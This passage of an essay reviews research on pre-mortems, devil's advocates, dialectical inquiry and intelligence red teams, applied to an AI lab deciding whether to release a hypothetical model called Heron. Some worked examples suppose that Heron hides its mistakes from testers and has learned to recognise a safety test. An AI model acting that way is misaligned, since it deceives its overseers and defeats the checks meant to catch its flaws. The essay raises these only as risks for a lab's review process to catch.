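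A pre-mortem can also give false comfort. Collins reports that in the flu-plan experiment, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group once participants had thought of solutions. Their improvements to the plan may have justified this. But a lab with five tests, each with an owner, may come to feel that it has dealt with Heron's risks when it has addressed only the five that eight people thought of in an hour.

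Miller and Rosenblum warn that in government a pre-mortem may leak, and that participants may use it to water down a plan or delay the work. So they held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. An AI lab has similar reasons for discretion, since journalists and lawyers would want a document in which its staff imagine how their model caused a disaster. If a lab hasn't mentioned pre-mortems publicly, that is weak evidence that it doesn't hold them.

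But stopping conditions need a written record, or people will remember them differently once they see the results. A lab could discard the raw list of reasons and keep the tests, owners and conditions, perhaps in the safety documents that OpenAI has proposed for training runs.

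## Does a devil's advocate inside the team improve the decision?

In a pre-mortem, everyone plays the critic for an hour. A lab could instead pick one member of Heron's team to argue against the plan while the others defend it. The Catholic Church long did something similar before it declared anyone a saint. According to Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), it created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 so that someone would make the whole case against each candidate, for instance by arguing that the miracles were fraudulent. It dropped the traditional post in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa, it asked the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had already called her a fraud and believed it, to argue against her.

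Psychologists have tested whether listeners respond differently to an appointed critic than to a sincere one, and whether a group with no sincere critic benefits from appointing one.

### Attacking a plan or proposing another

A devil's advocate only has to criticize the group's plan, without proposing a better one. In dialectical inquiry, which Richard Mason studied in a 1969 paper, the opposition must propose a rival plan based on contrary assumptions. The two sides debate, and the group then decides which assumptions to accept.

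Suppose the lab plans to offer Heron to all its customers in March. A devil's advocate might say that the monitoring system misses too much. In a dialectical inquiry, she would also have to propose an alternative, such as releasing Heron to 50 customers in March and to everyone else in September. The original plan assumes that the lab's tests have already shown what the monitoring misses, while hers assumes that only real use will. The managers can then debate which assumption is right, and that is more useful than debating whether she is being negative.

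Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry have usually done better than ordinary attempts to reach consensus. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies of such techniques since Mason's, and cites a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan among those showing that either method can improve decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers and found that groups using either method made better decisions and rethought their own assumptions more than consensus groups did. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using these methods also produced better recommendations than their average member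 did.

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments supports the same conclusion. However, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) describe its finding as one about individuals, who made better judgements after exposure to a devil's advocate. A manager who considers a critique alone doesn't have to back down in front of colleagues, so the benefit could be smaller in a meeting.

Managers in the 1989 experiment were also less willing to accept their group's decision if the group had used structured conflict. If Heron's engineers believe their bosses agreed to a delay because of a staged argument, they may not put much effort into the extra tests that the delay was for.

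Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Schweiger and colleagues found no difference between them. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, compared 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers ran simulated companies, and dialectical inquiry left the companies better placed for the long term and the participants more satisfied. According to Fjermestad, experiments tend to favour devil's advocacy, while case studies of real organisations support dialectical inquiry. A lab could reasonably choose by the kind of decision it faces. A rival plan helps people compare several ways to release Heron, but a critic may be enough when the lab is only deciding whether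 to start a training run.

### Does the objector have to mean it?

The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted devil's advocates for years before she tested them. In her first experiment, which she describes in Spirituality & Health, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and communicated only by computer. They read about a personal injury and chose how much compensation the victim should get, from eight ranges between under $75,000 and over $525,000. Everyone chose less than $150,000.

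The experimenters had written all the messages that participants received. Each participant learned that two of the others agreed with her. In some groups the remaining member agreed too, and in others that member wanted high compensation. Some participants believed that this was the dissenter's real opinion, while others read the same arguments but knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate.

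Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support the position they already held, so the exercise had apparently helped them practise defending it.

Groups may discount a devil's advocate because they don't know what she really believes. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested that possibility. Groups of four discussed a management problem over eight rounds, and one member was an accomplice who typed objections from a script. In one condition she appeared to be a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate, and the group knew that she agreed with her assigned position, knew that she disagreed with it, or did not know her view. Participants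 then listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted the solutions and judged their quality. The dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates, whose results did not differ detectably from one another.

Teams have good reason to pay less attention to someone who has been told to object. In the earlier invented figures, Heron had a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and a good reviewer objected to 80% of flawed models and 25% of sound ones. If that reviewer objects, the chance that Heron is flawed rises to 44%, which is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.20). A devil's advocate objects whether or not there is a flaw, so the chance stays at 20% unless the content of the argument changes it.

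But that reasoning can't explain the case of the sincere advocate. Her colleagues knew what she believed and heard the same arguments, yet appointing her as devil's advocate still removed the benefit. Nemeth suggests that playing a role shows none of the courage of real dissent, and that there is no point in trying to persuade an actor to change her mind. If Nemeth is right, the engineer who already thinks the monitoring is too weak is the worst person to appoint as Heron's devil's advocate, and the lab should let her object in her own name instead.

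Neither experiment shows that sincere dissent leads to the right decision. Nobody knows what compensation the victim deserved, and a group that thinks of many solutions can still adopt a bad one. To find out whether dissent improves decisions, researchers need a problem with a known answer.

### Disagreement when people know different things

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave such a problem to 135 groups of three students, who had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But in most groups, each member received only part of the information, in which C had three good points and three bad, and each rival had four good and two bad. In trials with other students, 87% of those who saw all the information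 chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share.

The researchers asked participants which candidate they preferred and used their answers to form groups, so any disagreement was real. When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the correct candidate, C. When members disagreed but all preferred wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose C. When members disagreed and one preferred C from the start, 26 of 42 groups (62%) chose C.

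Disagreement seems to have helped by making groups talk longer. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, while like-minded groups talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54%. One like-minded group brought up no facts at all, and its members ended the discussion after comparing preferences and finding that they agreed.

The evidence that a dissenter who is right improves the decision looks fairly strong, although the researchers could not randomly assign who favoured C. The evidence that a dissenter who is wrong also helps is much weaker, because the difference between 7% and 26% would have failed the usual test of statistical significance if just one more like-minded group had chosen C. Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in their 1985 caucus experiment and did not find it. Their groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time when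 members' preferences conflicted and 24% of the time when they agreed.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also gave 19 groups all the facts before the discussion, and every group chose C. This may be the experiment's most useful result for a lab. If each manager at the Heron meeting has read the same short list of facts for and against release, the group depends less on having the right dissenter. But somebody has to collect those facts first, and the experiment's 40 facts about pilots are much easier to absorb than 400 pages of test results.

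Teaching people why group discussions go wrong does not seem to be enough to improve their decisions. In *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, Klocke (2007) explained the problem to some groups and had them do an exercise that demonstrated it. They then discussed more of the information, but their decisions were no better. Real disagreement did improve decisions among groups that had received no training.

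### Can an appointed critic still help?

Schulz-Hardt's pilot experiment had no devil's advocates. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) added them to groups whose members held different facts. They believed they were the first to try this. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues warned that ill feeling could make a good decision harder to carry out, and that the benefit might shrink if the important facts were harder to piece together. They recommended the technique only for teams already used to constructive argument.

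A devil's advocate may also help a group that already disagrees. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) asked people how they would divide money between two options, then formed groups of three that either agreed or disagreed. Some groups of each kind had a devil's advocate. Over several rounds, escalation of commitment fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. The result was for the combination, although other researchers have cited it as a benefit of real disagreement.

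One possible explanation is that a sincere dissenter gives the group a reason to doubt, and the procedure makes people return to that doubt in every round instead of dropping it once it becomes tiresome. The experiment did not test this. As with Staw's students, it is also hard to say whether people who persisted were wrong to do so.

The table sets these results side by side.

| Study | Source of the objection | Compared with | Measure | Result |
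|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schweiger and colleagues | Structured conflict | Consensus | Decision quality | Better decisions, less acceptance |
| Nemeth and colleagues | Sincere dissenter | Three kinds of devil's advocate | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere dissenter did better |
| Schulz-Hardt and colleagues | Members who really disagreed | Like-minded groups | Choice of the best candidate | 26% or 62%, against 7% |
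| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Real disagreement plus a devil's advocate | Groups lacking one or both | Escalation of commitment | Less escalation |
| Waddell and colleagues | Devil's advocate | Free discussion | Decision quality and personal conflict | Better decisions, more conflict |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because some studies compare a devil's advocate with no opposition and others with a sincere dissenter. The advocate often does better than no opposition and worse than a sincere dissenter. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) supports this ranking with 201 employees and managers. Like-minded groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement prevented this more effectively than a devil's advocate did. A lab can therefore reasonably appoint a devil's advocate when nobody disagrees, as long as it has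 first made a serious effort to find sincere dissenters.

Nemeth's scripts had devil's advocates and sincere dissenters make identical arguments. This was the right way to isolate sincerity, but it also kept the devil's advocates from contributing new facts, as an appointed critic could in practice. A lab could give Heron's devil's advocate two weeks and access to the test logs, and she might find a fact that none of her colleagues knew. They could check it even if they doubted her motives.

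Nemeth herself praises a practice of this more laborious kind. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she tells Schlitz that staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital decide which stock to buy, then spend several days writing about why the decision is wrong. They must also answer questions about what they wrote. Nemeth thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as a group without a dissenter can get, but she gives no figures on whether it has improved the firm's investments. Heron's sponsors could write a similar memo before sign-off. They would know the weak points better than most outsiders, though they might not be willing to write them down.

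### Hearing an objection is not the same as using it

People can find a good objection interesting and still not change their decision. Of the 42 pilot-selection groups that had a member who favoured the right candidate, 16 chose someone else.

In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021) tried to help groups connect their conflicting arguments. Groups of students discussed whether welfare recipients should have to work for the state, and each group then wrote a joint statement. Trained coders who did not know which condition a statement came from rated it from 1 to 7. A statement scored 1 if it recognised only one point of view, 3 if it recognised several, and 5 if it also explained how they were related, for instance by weighing the risks of each. Scores above 5 also required an overall principle.

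Each condition had 12 groups of four. Groups whose members agreed at the start averaged 2.33, and groups whose members disagreed averaged 3.00. In the last condition, two people who agreed talked for seven minutes and summed up their discussion. A third person, who disagreed, then joined and gave her opinion. After another seven minutes, the group summed up again and the fourth person joined. These groups averaged 3.75.

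The scores rise in the order the researchers predicted, but each condition had only 12 groups. Between the two conditions with disagreement, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.75 or more about one time in eight. The groups that summed up also admitted members one at a time, so either step could have helped. The scores measure how well a statement handles several points of view, not whether it is right.

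Students who worked alone averaged 3.00, the same as groups that simply disagreed. When the researchers sorted the solo students into imaginary groups of four and took the best score in each, the average was 3.92. So even the most successful group procedure did only about as well as asking four people to write separately and choosing the best answer, assuming somebody could recognise it.

Summing up still takes little enough effort for a lab to try. After the engineer says that Heron's monitoring is too weak, the person who most wants to launch could restate her objection until she agrees that he has it right. He could then say what the lab should do if she is correct. If he can't, the group has heard her objection without using it. Nobody in the experiment tested this extension of Brodbeck's procedure, but it would at least show whether people had understood what they were voting on.

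### The same critic, month after month

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a couple of hours, but a devil's advocate on the Heron project might hold the role for a year. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* warns that someone who always takes the contrary view becomes a "broken record" and colleagues stop listening. Its example is Henry Wallich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve in the 1970s, who complained that his repeated dissents over inflation had lost their effect.

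Wallich's dissent was sincere and his colleagues still grew bored with it, so sincerity does not protect a dissenter from this problem. Their boredom did not mean he was wrong, since American inflation was in double figures by the end of the decade. If people at a lab sigh whenever a particular researcher speaks, the lab should treat that as information about the meeting and only weak evidence about the model.

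Chief Learning Officer suggests rotating the role, as one hospital group's chief executive did, or giving it to two people so that they can support each other. In technical work, though, an advocate who serves for only a month may never understand the monitoring system well enough to criticise it. Changing the advocate at each gate would be a reasonable compromise, because each advocate would have months to learn about Heron without having objected to every earlier decision.

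Some evidence suggests that groups also improve with practice. As the managers studied by Schweiger and colleagues gained experience with the methods, they made better decisions, took less time and reacted to the methods more favourably. So a lab should probably keep using the same procedure but change who plays devil's advocate.

Devil's advocates can also start too early. Chief Learning Officer advises against using them while a team is still coming up with ideas, because people who expect an immediate attack will keep their suggestions to themselves. This is a practitioner's advice, not an experimental result, but it fits the pre-mortem, which also starts only once there is a plan to criticise. For Heron, the advocate would first be useful after the lab has several options for monitoring and before its leaders have said which they prefer.

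### From student groups to an AI lab

Some participants in this research were managers, but Fjermestad notes that the experimental groups consisted mostly of students and that the experiments left out leadership. This is a serious omission for anyone designing a release process. The students choosing a pilot had no boss in the room, and a right answer earned them only a chance to win a music voucher. They also had no earlier work invested in any candidate, whereas a release team may have spent a year training the model it is judging.

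The experimenters also told the students that one candidate was clearly the best and that each group member had some unique information. Managers deciding whether to release Heron may never find out whether they were right, and nobody will tell them that an engineer in the meeting has read a log they haven't. Real groups might therefore share less information than the students did and have more to gain from dissent.

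Dissent is riskier at work, however, because an engineer who delays Heron may annoy the person who decides her promotion, while a student annoys only two strangers she will never see again. De Dreu and Weingart observe that disagreement seems to improve group decisions, but that the benefit quickly breaks down as conflict intensifies. The personal conflict that Waddell found in a short exercise could be worse in a team that has to work together for another year.

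Appointing a devil's advocate may bring out objections that people would otherwise keep to themselves, whether or not it makes those objections less persuasive. A junior employee who would never contradict the chief executive on her own can do so if the chief executive has told her to. Nemeth's experiments could not measure that benefit, because the accomplice playing the critic always spoke up. If nobody would object without being appointed, the appointed critic should be compared with having no critic, rather than with a sincere dissenter who speaks up.

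The experiments make it plausible that people respond differently to sincere and assigned critics, and that disagreement brings out facts. But a lab can't use them to estimate whether a devil's advocate would raise its chance of catching a flaw in Heron by 2% or 20%.

### Devil's advocates played by language models

Several researchers have tried giving the role of devil's advocate to a language model, since it has no career to protect. Chiang and colleagues built an AI devil's advocate in 2024 for groups making decisions with AI assistance. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Chiang and colleagues for the finding that groups can rely too heavily on AI advice. This is also a risk with an AI critic, because people may accept its fluent objections without checking them, even though they may dismiss a human devil's advocate because she is acting.

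Lee and colleagues designed a system for people who disagree with the majority and are afraid to say so. Someone with a doubt sends a private message to an AI model, which rewords it and presents it to the group chat as its own opinion, so nobody else knows who raised it. If no such message arrives, the model generates a counterargument from what the group has said so far, and another component checks that it isn't repeating itself. The model posts after roughly every eight human messages. The 2025 paper describes the design but does not test whether it improves group decisions.

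The two functions deserve separate judgements. A counterargument that the model invents has the same weakness as one from a devil's advocate, because everyone knows that the system will object whatever the group decides. In a discussion of 200 messages it would object about 25 times, which would probably become repetitive.

Having the model pass on an employee's doubt is more promising, but it makes authentic dissent look like role-play. Nemeth's results suggest that this could make the dissent much less effective. Relaying doubts may still be worthwhile if employees would otherwise stay silent. Suppose that 30% of employees with a serious doubt about Heron would voice it openly, and that 90% would send it through the model. The lab would hear three times as many doubts, so relaying would be the better choice as long as a relayed doubt was more than a third as likely to change the decision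 as one voiced in person.

Objectors may not stay anonymous in a small team. If the model mentions a strange test run and only one engineer has read its logs, everybody will know who wrote to it. Anonymity also means the team can ask a follow-up question only if the system can relay it. For a doubt about a model's safety, that exchange might matter more than the original message. Lee and colleagues also warn that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases.

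If an AI lab used one of its own models to argue against releasing Heron, the people who want to launch Heron might also have trained the critic, or at least written its instructions. Another company's model would be more independent, but the lab would have to share its confidential test results with a competitor's system.

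## What have intelligence agencies learned about when to challenge a judgement?

Intelligence agencies have organised disagreement among their staff for about fifty years. Their analysts write assessments for presidents and generals, often from limited evidence, and some of their mistakes have left countries unprepared for war. To avoid repeating them, agencies adopted structured analytic techniques, procedures that require analysts to set out their reasoning step by step so that others can challenge it.

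### A technique for each stage

*A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), the CIA's guide for its analysts, describes 12 of these techniques and explains when each is useful. A key assumptions check belongs near the start, because a false assumption affects where people look for evidence afterwards. Analysts write down everything they are taking for granted, challenge each item, and keep only what must be true for their judgement to hold. The primer's example is the hunt for a sniper around Washington in 2002. Investigators based much of the search on the assumption that the sniper was a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were two Black men in a blue car. Analysts can repeat the check before they finish, in case new evidence has undermined an assumption.

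In the middle of a project, analysts risk settling on one explanation too soon. To prevent this, the CIA uses analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts draw a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark each piece of evidence as consistent, inconsistent or neutral for each explanation. Then they try to eliminate explanations instead of confirming their favourite. The primer applies this method to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, where the suspects were a strange cult, a terrorist group, a political movement and a criminal gang.

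Looking for inconsistencies helps because a lot of evidence fits every explanation. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron hides its mistakes. Heron then passes a standard honesty test, which 95% of honest models and 85% of mistake-hiding models would pass. Passing lowers the chance that Heron hides its mistakes only slightly, to 18%. If an engineer then finds an unreported error in the logs, which would happen with 40% of mistake-hiding models and 5% of honest ones, the chance rises to 64%.

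Analysts should also agree on a list of observable warning signs and check it periodically. This can make disputes less personal, because colleagues argue about whether a sign has appeared rather than who has better judgement.

Devil's advocacy comes near the end because the critic needs a firm view to attack. The CIA recommends it when nearly everyone agrees on something important. The critic builds the best possible case for a different explanation, and if the consensus survives, analysts can be more confident in it. In an AI lab, though, the end of the project is also when the critic's audience has the most reason to want the critic to fail.

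### Outsiders chosen for their views

In 1976, outsiders challenged an American estimate of Soviet nuclear forces while government analysts were still writing it. A presidential advisory board believed that earlier estimates had understated the Soviet build-up. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the board's chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975. William Colby, who ran the CIA, put the board off, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to an experiment in 1976.

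The outsiders, whom the press called Team B, worked in three teams. Two examined technical questions, and the third examined Soviet aims. They saw the same data as the government's analysts and wrote their reports separately. The two sides met formally three times once the outsiders had first drafts. The outsiders could criticise the official estimate but had no power to change it.

The technical teams and the government's analysts learned from each other, and the Senate committee thought those teams had clearly helped. The argument over Soviet aims was much less productive. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the group's task as finding out whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates held. The organisers filled that team with people from one side of the debate, which the committee thought settled the outcome in advance.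 The organisers had also agreed that the team would write alternatives to the new estimate, but it spent much of its time attacking old ones.

These were authentic dissenters, so Nemeth's experiments suggest they had an advantage over people playing a role. But their sincerity was not evidence that they were right, since the organisers had chosen them for their views. If Heron's sponsors picked only reviewers who thought AI risk was exaggerated, everyone could predict what the reviewers would say, even if they were sincere.

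The government's side made mistakes too. It sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Then someone leaked the dispute to the press, which gave a garbled and one-sided account. One newspaper reported that the outsiders had completely reversed the estimate, but the committee found this was false. In his separate comments, Senator Gary Hart called the exercise a cover for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, and thought it had intimidated people with more moderate views. The historian Giordana Pulcini notes that scholars usually treat the episode as politics distorting intelligence, but adds that it was not the only attempt at the time to change the estimates.

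The committee did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union. It wanted outside critiques to continue, but by reviewers with a range of views and with closer supervision of how they worked.

### Dissents in the estimate on Iraq

Hart also pointed out that the agencies already had a way to disagree. Any department that helped write a national estimate could record a dissent from all or part of it. Several did so in the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which Congress received before it voted to authorise war.

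The CIA's director ordered the estimate in mid-September, after senators asked for one, and the agencies approved it on 1 October, though such documents often take months. The estimate said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement, saying that the evidence did not make a compelling case. The Energy Department, whose staff included the government's experts on enriching uranium, thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enrichment. The Air Force doubted that Iraq was designing its small drones mainly to spread germs or chemicals.

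After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The dissenters had been right on several points but wrong on others. The State Department accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the Energy Department, despite its doubts about the tubes, agreed that the nuclear programme was under way.

The rush probably made the estimate worse, but at least one objection was not late. The Senate committee's 2004 inquiry found that the Energy Department had been disputing the CIA's view of the tubes since 2001. By the time of the estimate, the argument was more than a year old and neither side had persuaded the other. Most agencies sided with the CIA, and the estimate noted that others disagreed.

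Few readers had much chance to weigh the dissents. The State Department called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but did so in an annex to a document of more than 90 pages. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. The public version, released three days after the classified one, did not name any of the dissenting agencies.

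A RAND study of how American analysts work quotes the Senate committee's finding that most of the main judgements in the estimate of Iraq's weapons either overstated the evidence or had no support in it. The committee also found that the agencies had procedures for challenging a shared assumption but didn't use them, because the assumption that Iraq was hiding weapons was so strong. A lab that lets the release team decide whether Heron needs a devil's advocate could have the same problem, because a confident team will see no need for one.

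### A red team days before the bin Laden raid

By April 2011 the CIA had been watching a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, for about eight months. A courier who had worked for Osama bin Laden lived there, and so did a tall man who walked in the courtyard but never left. Nobody had identified the tall man. Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012) and Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012) describe how President Obama decided whether to send in soldiers.

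In the last days before Obama decided on the raid, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, Michael Leiter, asked a red team of a few analysts who had not worked on the case to review the evidence. The CIA's lead analyst put the chance that the man was bin Laden at 95%, and several colleagues said about 80%. The agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%, partly because he remembered how convincing the case against Iraq had seemed. The red team's estimates ran from about 40% to 60%. Obama said the odds were about fifty-fifty, and the next morning he approved the raid, which found bin Laden there.

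The red team could only present its view, and its work did not change the decision. Such work can still be useful, because a lower probability changes a decision only if it falls below the threshold for acting. Suppose that finding bin Laden was worth 100 units and raiding the wrong house would have done 50 units of harm. The raid is then worth attempting if the chance that he is there exceeds one in three (50 ÷ 150), so the choice is the same at the red team's lowest figure as at the lead analyst's 95%. If raiding the wrong house would have done 200 units of harm, the chance would have to exceed two in three. The raid would then have been worth attempting at the lead analyst's figure, but waiting would have been better at the red team's.

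His presence also doesn't prove that the red team judged badly. Events with a 40% chance often happen, and one result can't show which group of analysts was better calibrated. The red team had only the same reports as everyone else, but gave them less weight.

In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argue that this range of numbers caused officials needless difficulty. Someone who has to choose immediately needs a single best estimate that combines all the others. The reasons for the disagreement matter when deciding whether more information would be likely to change that estimate enough to justify waiting. Heron's leaders could use the same distinction. If three reviewers put the chance of a serious flaw at 10%, 20% and 60%, the leaders should ask whether another month of testing would bring those figures closer together, and what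 they would lose by waiting.

### Israel's permanent devil's advocate

Israel's military intelligence service has had a devil's advocate for about fifty years. In October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose analysts had held on to the belief that they would not attack. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, write that the commission of inquiry into the war recommended a unit to challenge such beliefs. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, published in the CIA's journal, describes American agencies' interest in the idea after the same war.

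The unit can say what it likes. Its memos go directly to the head of military intelligence and the main decision makers (Kuperwasser, 2007, *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*), but it can't compel anyone to act on them.

In September 2023, most senior Israeli officials thought that Hamas wanted to keep Gaza quiet. The head of the IDF's devil's advocate unit argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were drawing closer and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering. According to the Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a television report, he sent papers to senior military and political leaders on September 21 and 26 and spoke at an annual strategy session on September 26. He repeated his case at a meeting held by the head of military intelligence on September 27, ten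 days before Hamas attacked on October 7.

These dates come from a letter he wrote two months after the attack, when everyone in Israeli intelligence had a reason to remember having warned about it. The papers went to many people, so he is unlikely to have invented them. By his own account, he warned of a confrontation soon but did not name a day or predict an invasion of that size.

It is also hard to know how seriously a reader should have taken him, because four warnings that came true are weak evidence without a count of those that did not. Suppose the unit challenges 20 assessments a year and one of them is badly wrong. A general who ignored every memo would be right 95% of the time, and might think this was good judgement.

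The unit was also tiny, with one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell, although they doubt that more staff would have persuaded leaders who dismissed everyone else too. *7 October* (Bar, 2024) counts four strategic warnings from military intelligence and the domestic security service before the attack, with another due the day after it.

Some of the people the leaders dismissed were authentic dissenters with detailed evidence. Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for a large attack more than a year earlier. A sergeant in the signals intelligence unit wrote that Hamas was now rehearsing it, and a senior officer replied that the scenario sounded imaginary. Soldiers watching the border reported men with maps examining the fence, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly. Hanauer and Connell describe a commander who threatened one of the soldiers with a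 court martial if she kept talking about it. Israeli leaders therefore rejected both assigned and sincere objections, so the difference Nemeth measured between the two would not have mattered much.

The best opportunity to act probably came when Israel obtained the plan. Senior officers decided that it was only an aspiration, so nobody told analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was carrying it out. The officers could have disagreed about Hamas's intentions and still agreed on a list of signs, such as rehearsals or daily visits to the fence, that would force them to reconsider. Instead, each report reached someone who already had an explanation for it. The chief of staff made the first known request by a senior leader for a sceptical review of the evidence on Gaza about three hours before the attack on October 7.

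INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a review of a book by former Israeli intelligence officials, describes how hard it is to keep a unit that challenges analysts' judgements useful for decades. Constant criticism strains its relations with the analysts, who may stop including it in their discussions, and then it knows too little to criticise them well. According to the book, the unit was most effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the person running it. The book also argues that the unit should be judged by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, rather than by whether its own assessments come true. That is a sensible standard for someone whose job is to disagree, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because the unit could meet it without ever changing an assessment.

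Israel repeated the mistake of 1973 although the office it had created to prevent this still existed. The military's own findings include a lack of critical internal review, according to a summary by the Center for Israel Education (2025). Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, argues that groupthink and contempt for the enemy had returned even though Israel had spent decades studying 1973.

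The table compares the challengers in the four cases.

| Subject | When they objected | What they could do | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet forces, 1976 | While analysts were writing the estimate | Write a rival report | Technical points, but little on Soviet aims |
| Iraqi weapons, 2002 | From 2001 on the tubes, and while agencies wrote the estimate | Record a dissent | The text, but not the main judgements |
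| Bin Laden's compound, 2011 | Days before the decision | Give their own probability | The president's confidence, perhaps, but not his choice |
| Hamas, 2023 | 10 to 16 days before the attack | Write and speak to senior leaders | Nothing known |

Timing alone does not explain these results. The Energy Department objected more than a year ahead and lost the argument, while the 2011 red team arrived in the last week and the president listened to it. None of the challengers had a veto, so the cases can't show what one would have done. The cases are also a poor sample, because historians write about disasters and famous raids, and hardly anyone would hear of a devil's advocate who corrected a draft estimate.

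### Do the techniques make analysts more accurate?

Agencies adopted most of these techniques because they seemed sensible, and researchers tested them later, if at all. A RAND study (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that American intelligence agencies had made little effort to learn whether the techniques improved analysis. In the small sample of intelligence reports that RAND reviewed, those that used the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes and implications, but that does not show that their conclusions were more often correct. Hanauer and Connell think the techniques would have helped Israel's analysts in 2023, which is plausible but goes beyond this evidence.

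*Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2018) argues that these techniques have two basic weaknesses. Many push judgement in one direction, such as towards less certainty. This helps an overconfident analyst but harms one who was already too cautious, and nobody checks beforehand which kind is using the technique. The techniques can also add random error. An analyst who breaks one question into 40 small ratings can be inconsistent in each of them, and two analysts who fill in the same table may reach different answers for no good reason.

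Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses have mostly been disappointing. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method made people less prone to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only if they had no professional experience of analysis. Martha Whitesmith did not find that it reduced this bias in her own tests, which she reports in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020).

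David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a correct answer. The analysts had to work out how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four tribes, using information about how common certain traits were in each. Half had been trained in the technique and had to use it. They were no more accurate than the others, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. Accuracy did improve when the researchers afterwards adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaged the answers of several analysts.

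Averaging works because people's random errors partly cancel. If four reviewers' estimates of Heron's risk are each typically off by 20 percentage points, and the errors are independent, their average will typically be off by about 10. Averaging doesn't reduce errors that all the reviewers share. If all four rely on a test that Heron has learned to recognise, their average will be wrong for the same reason as their individual estimates.

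This research weakens the case for one well-known technique, at least in the form tested. It provides much less evidence about a key assumptions check or a list of warning signs, which are quicker and serve a different purpose. A lab could reasonably use both while remaining skeptical of an elaborate scoring table. It could also ask several reviewers to write down the probability that Heron has a serious flaw before they discuss it, then average their answers.

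### Estimating a danger and deciding to release a model

An intelligence analyst tries to discover a fact that somebody is hiding, such as who lives in a house. Heron's leaders have to decide what to do, which also depends on how much harm they will accept and what they would gain. If a lab mixes these questions, a reviewer may say "the risk is low" when they mean that the launch is worth the risk. The lab can avoid this by asking reviewers for the probability of each kind of harm and leaving the choice to the people who have to answer for it, as it was left to the president in 2011.

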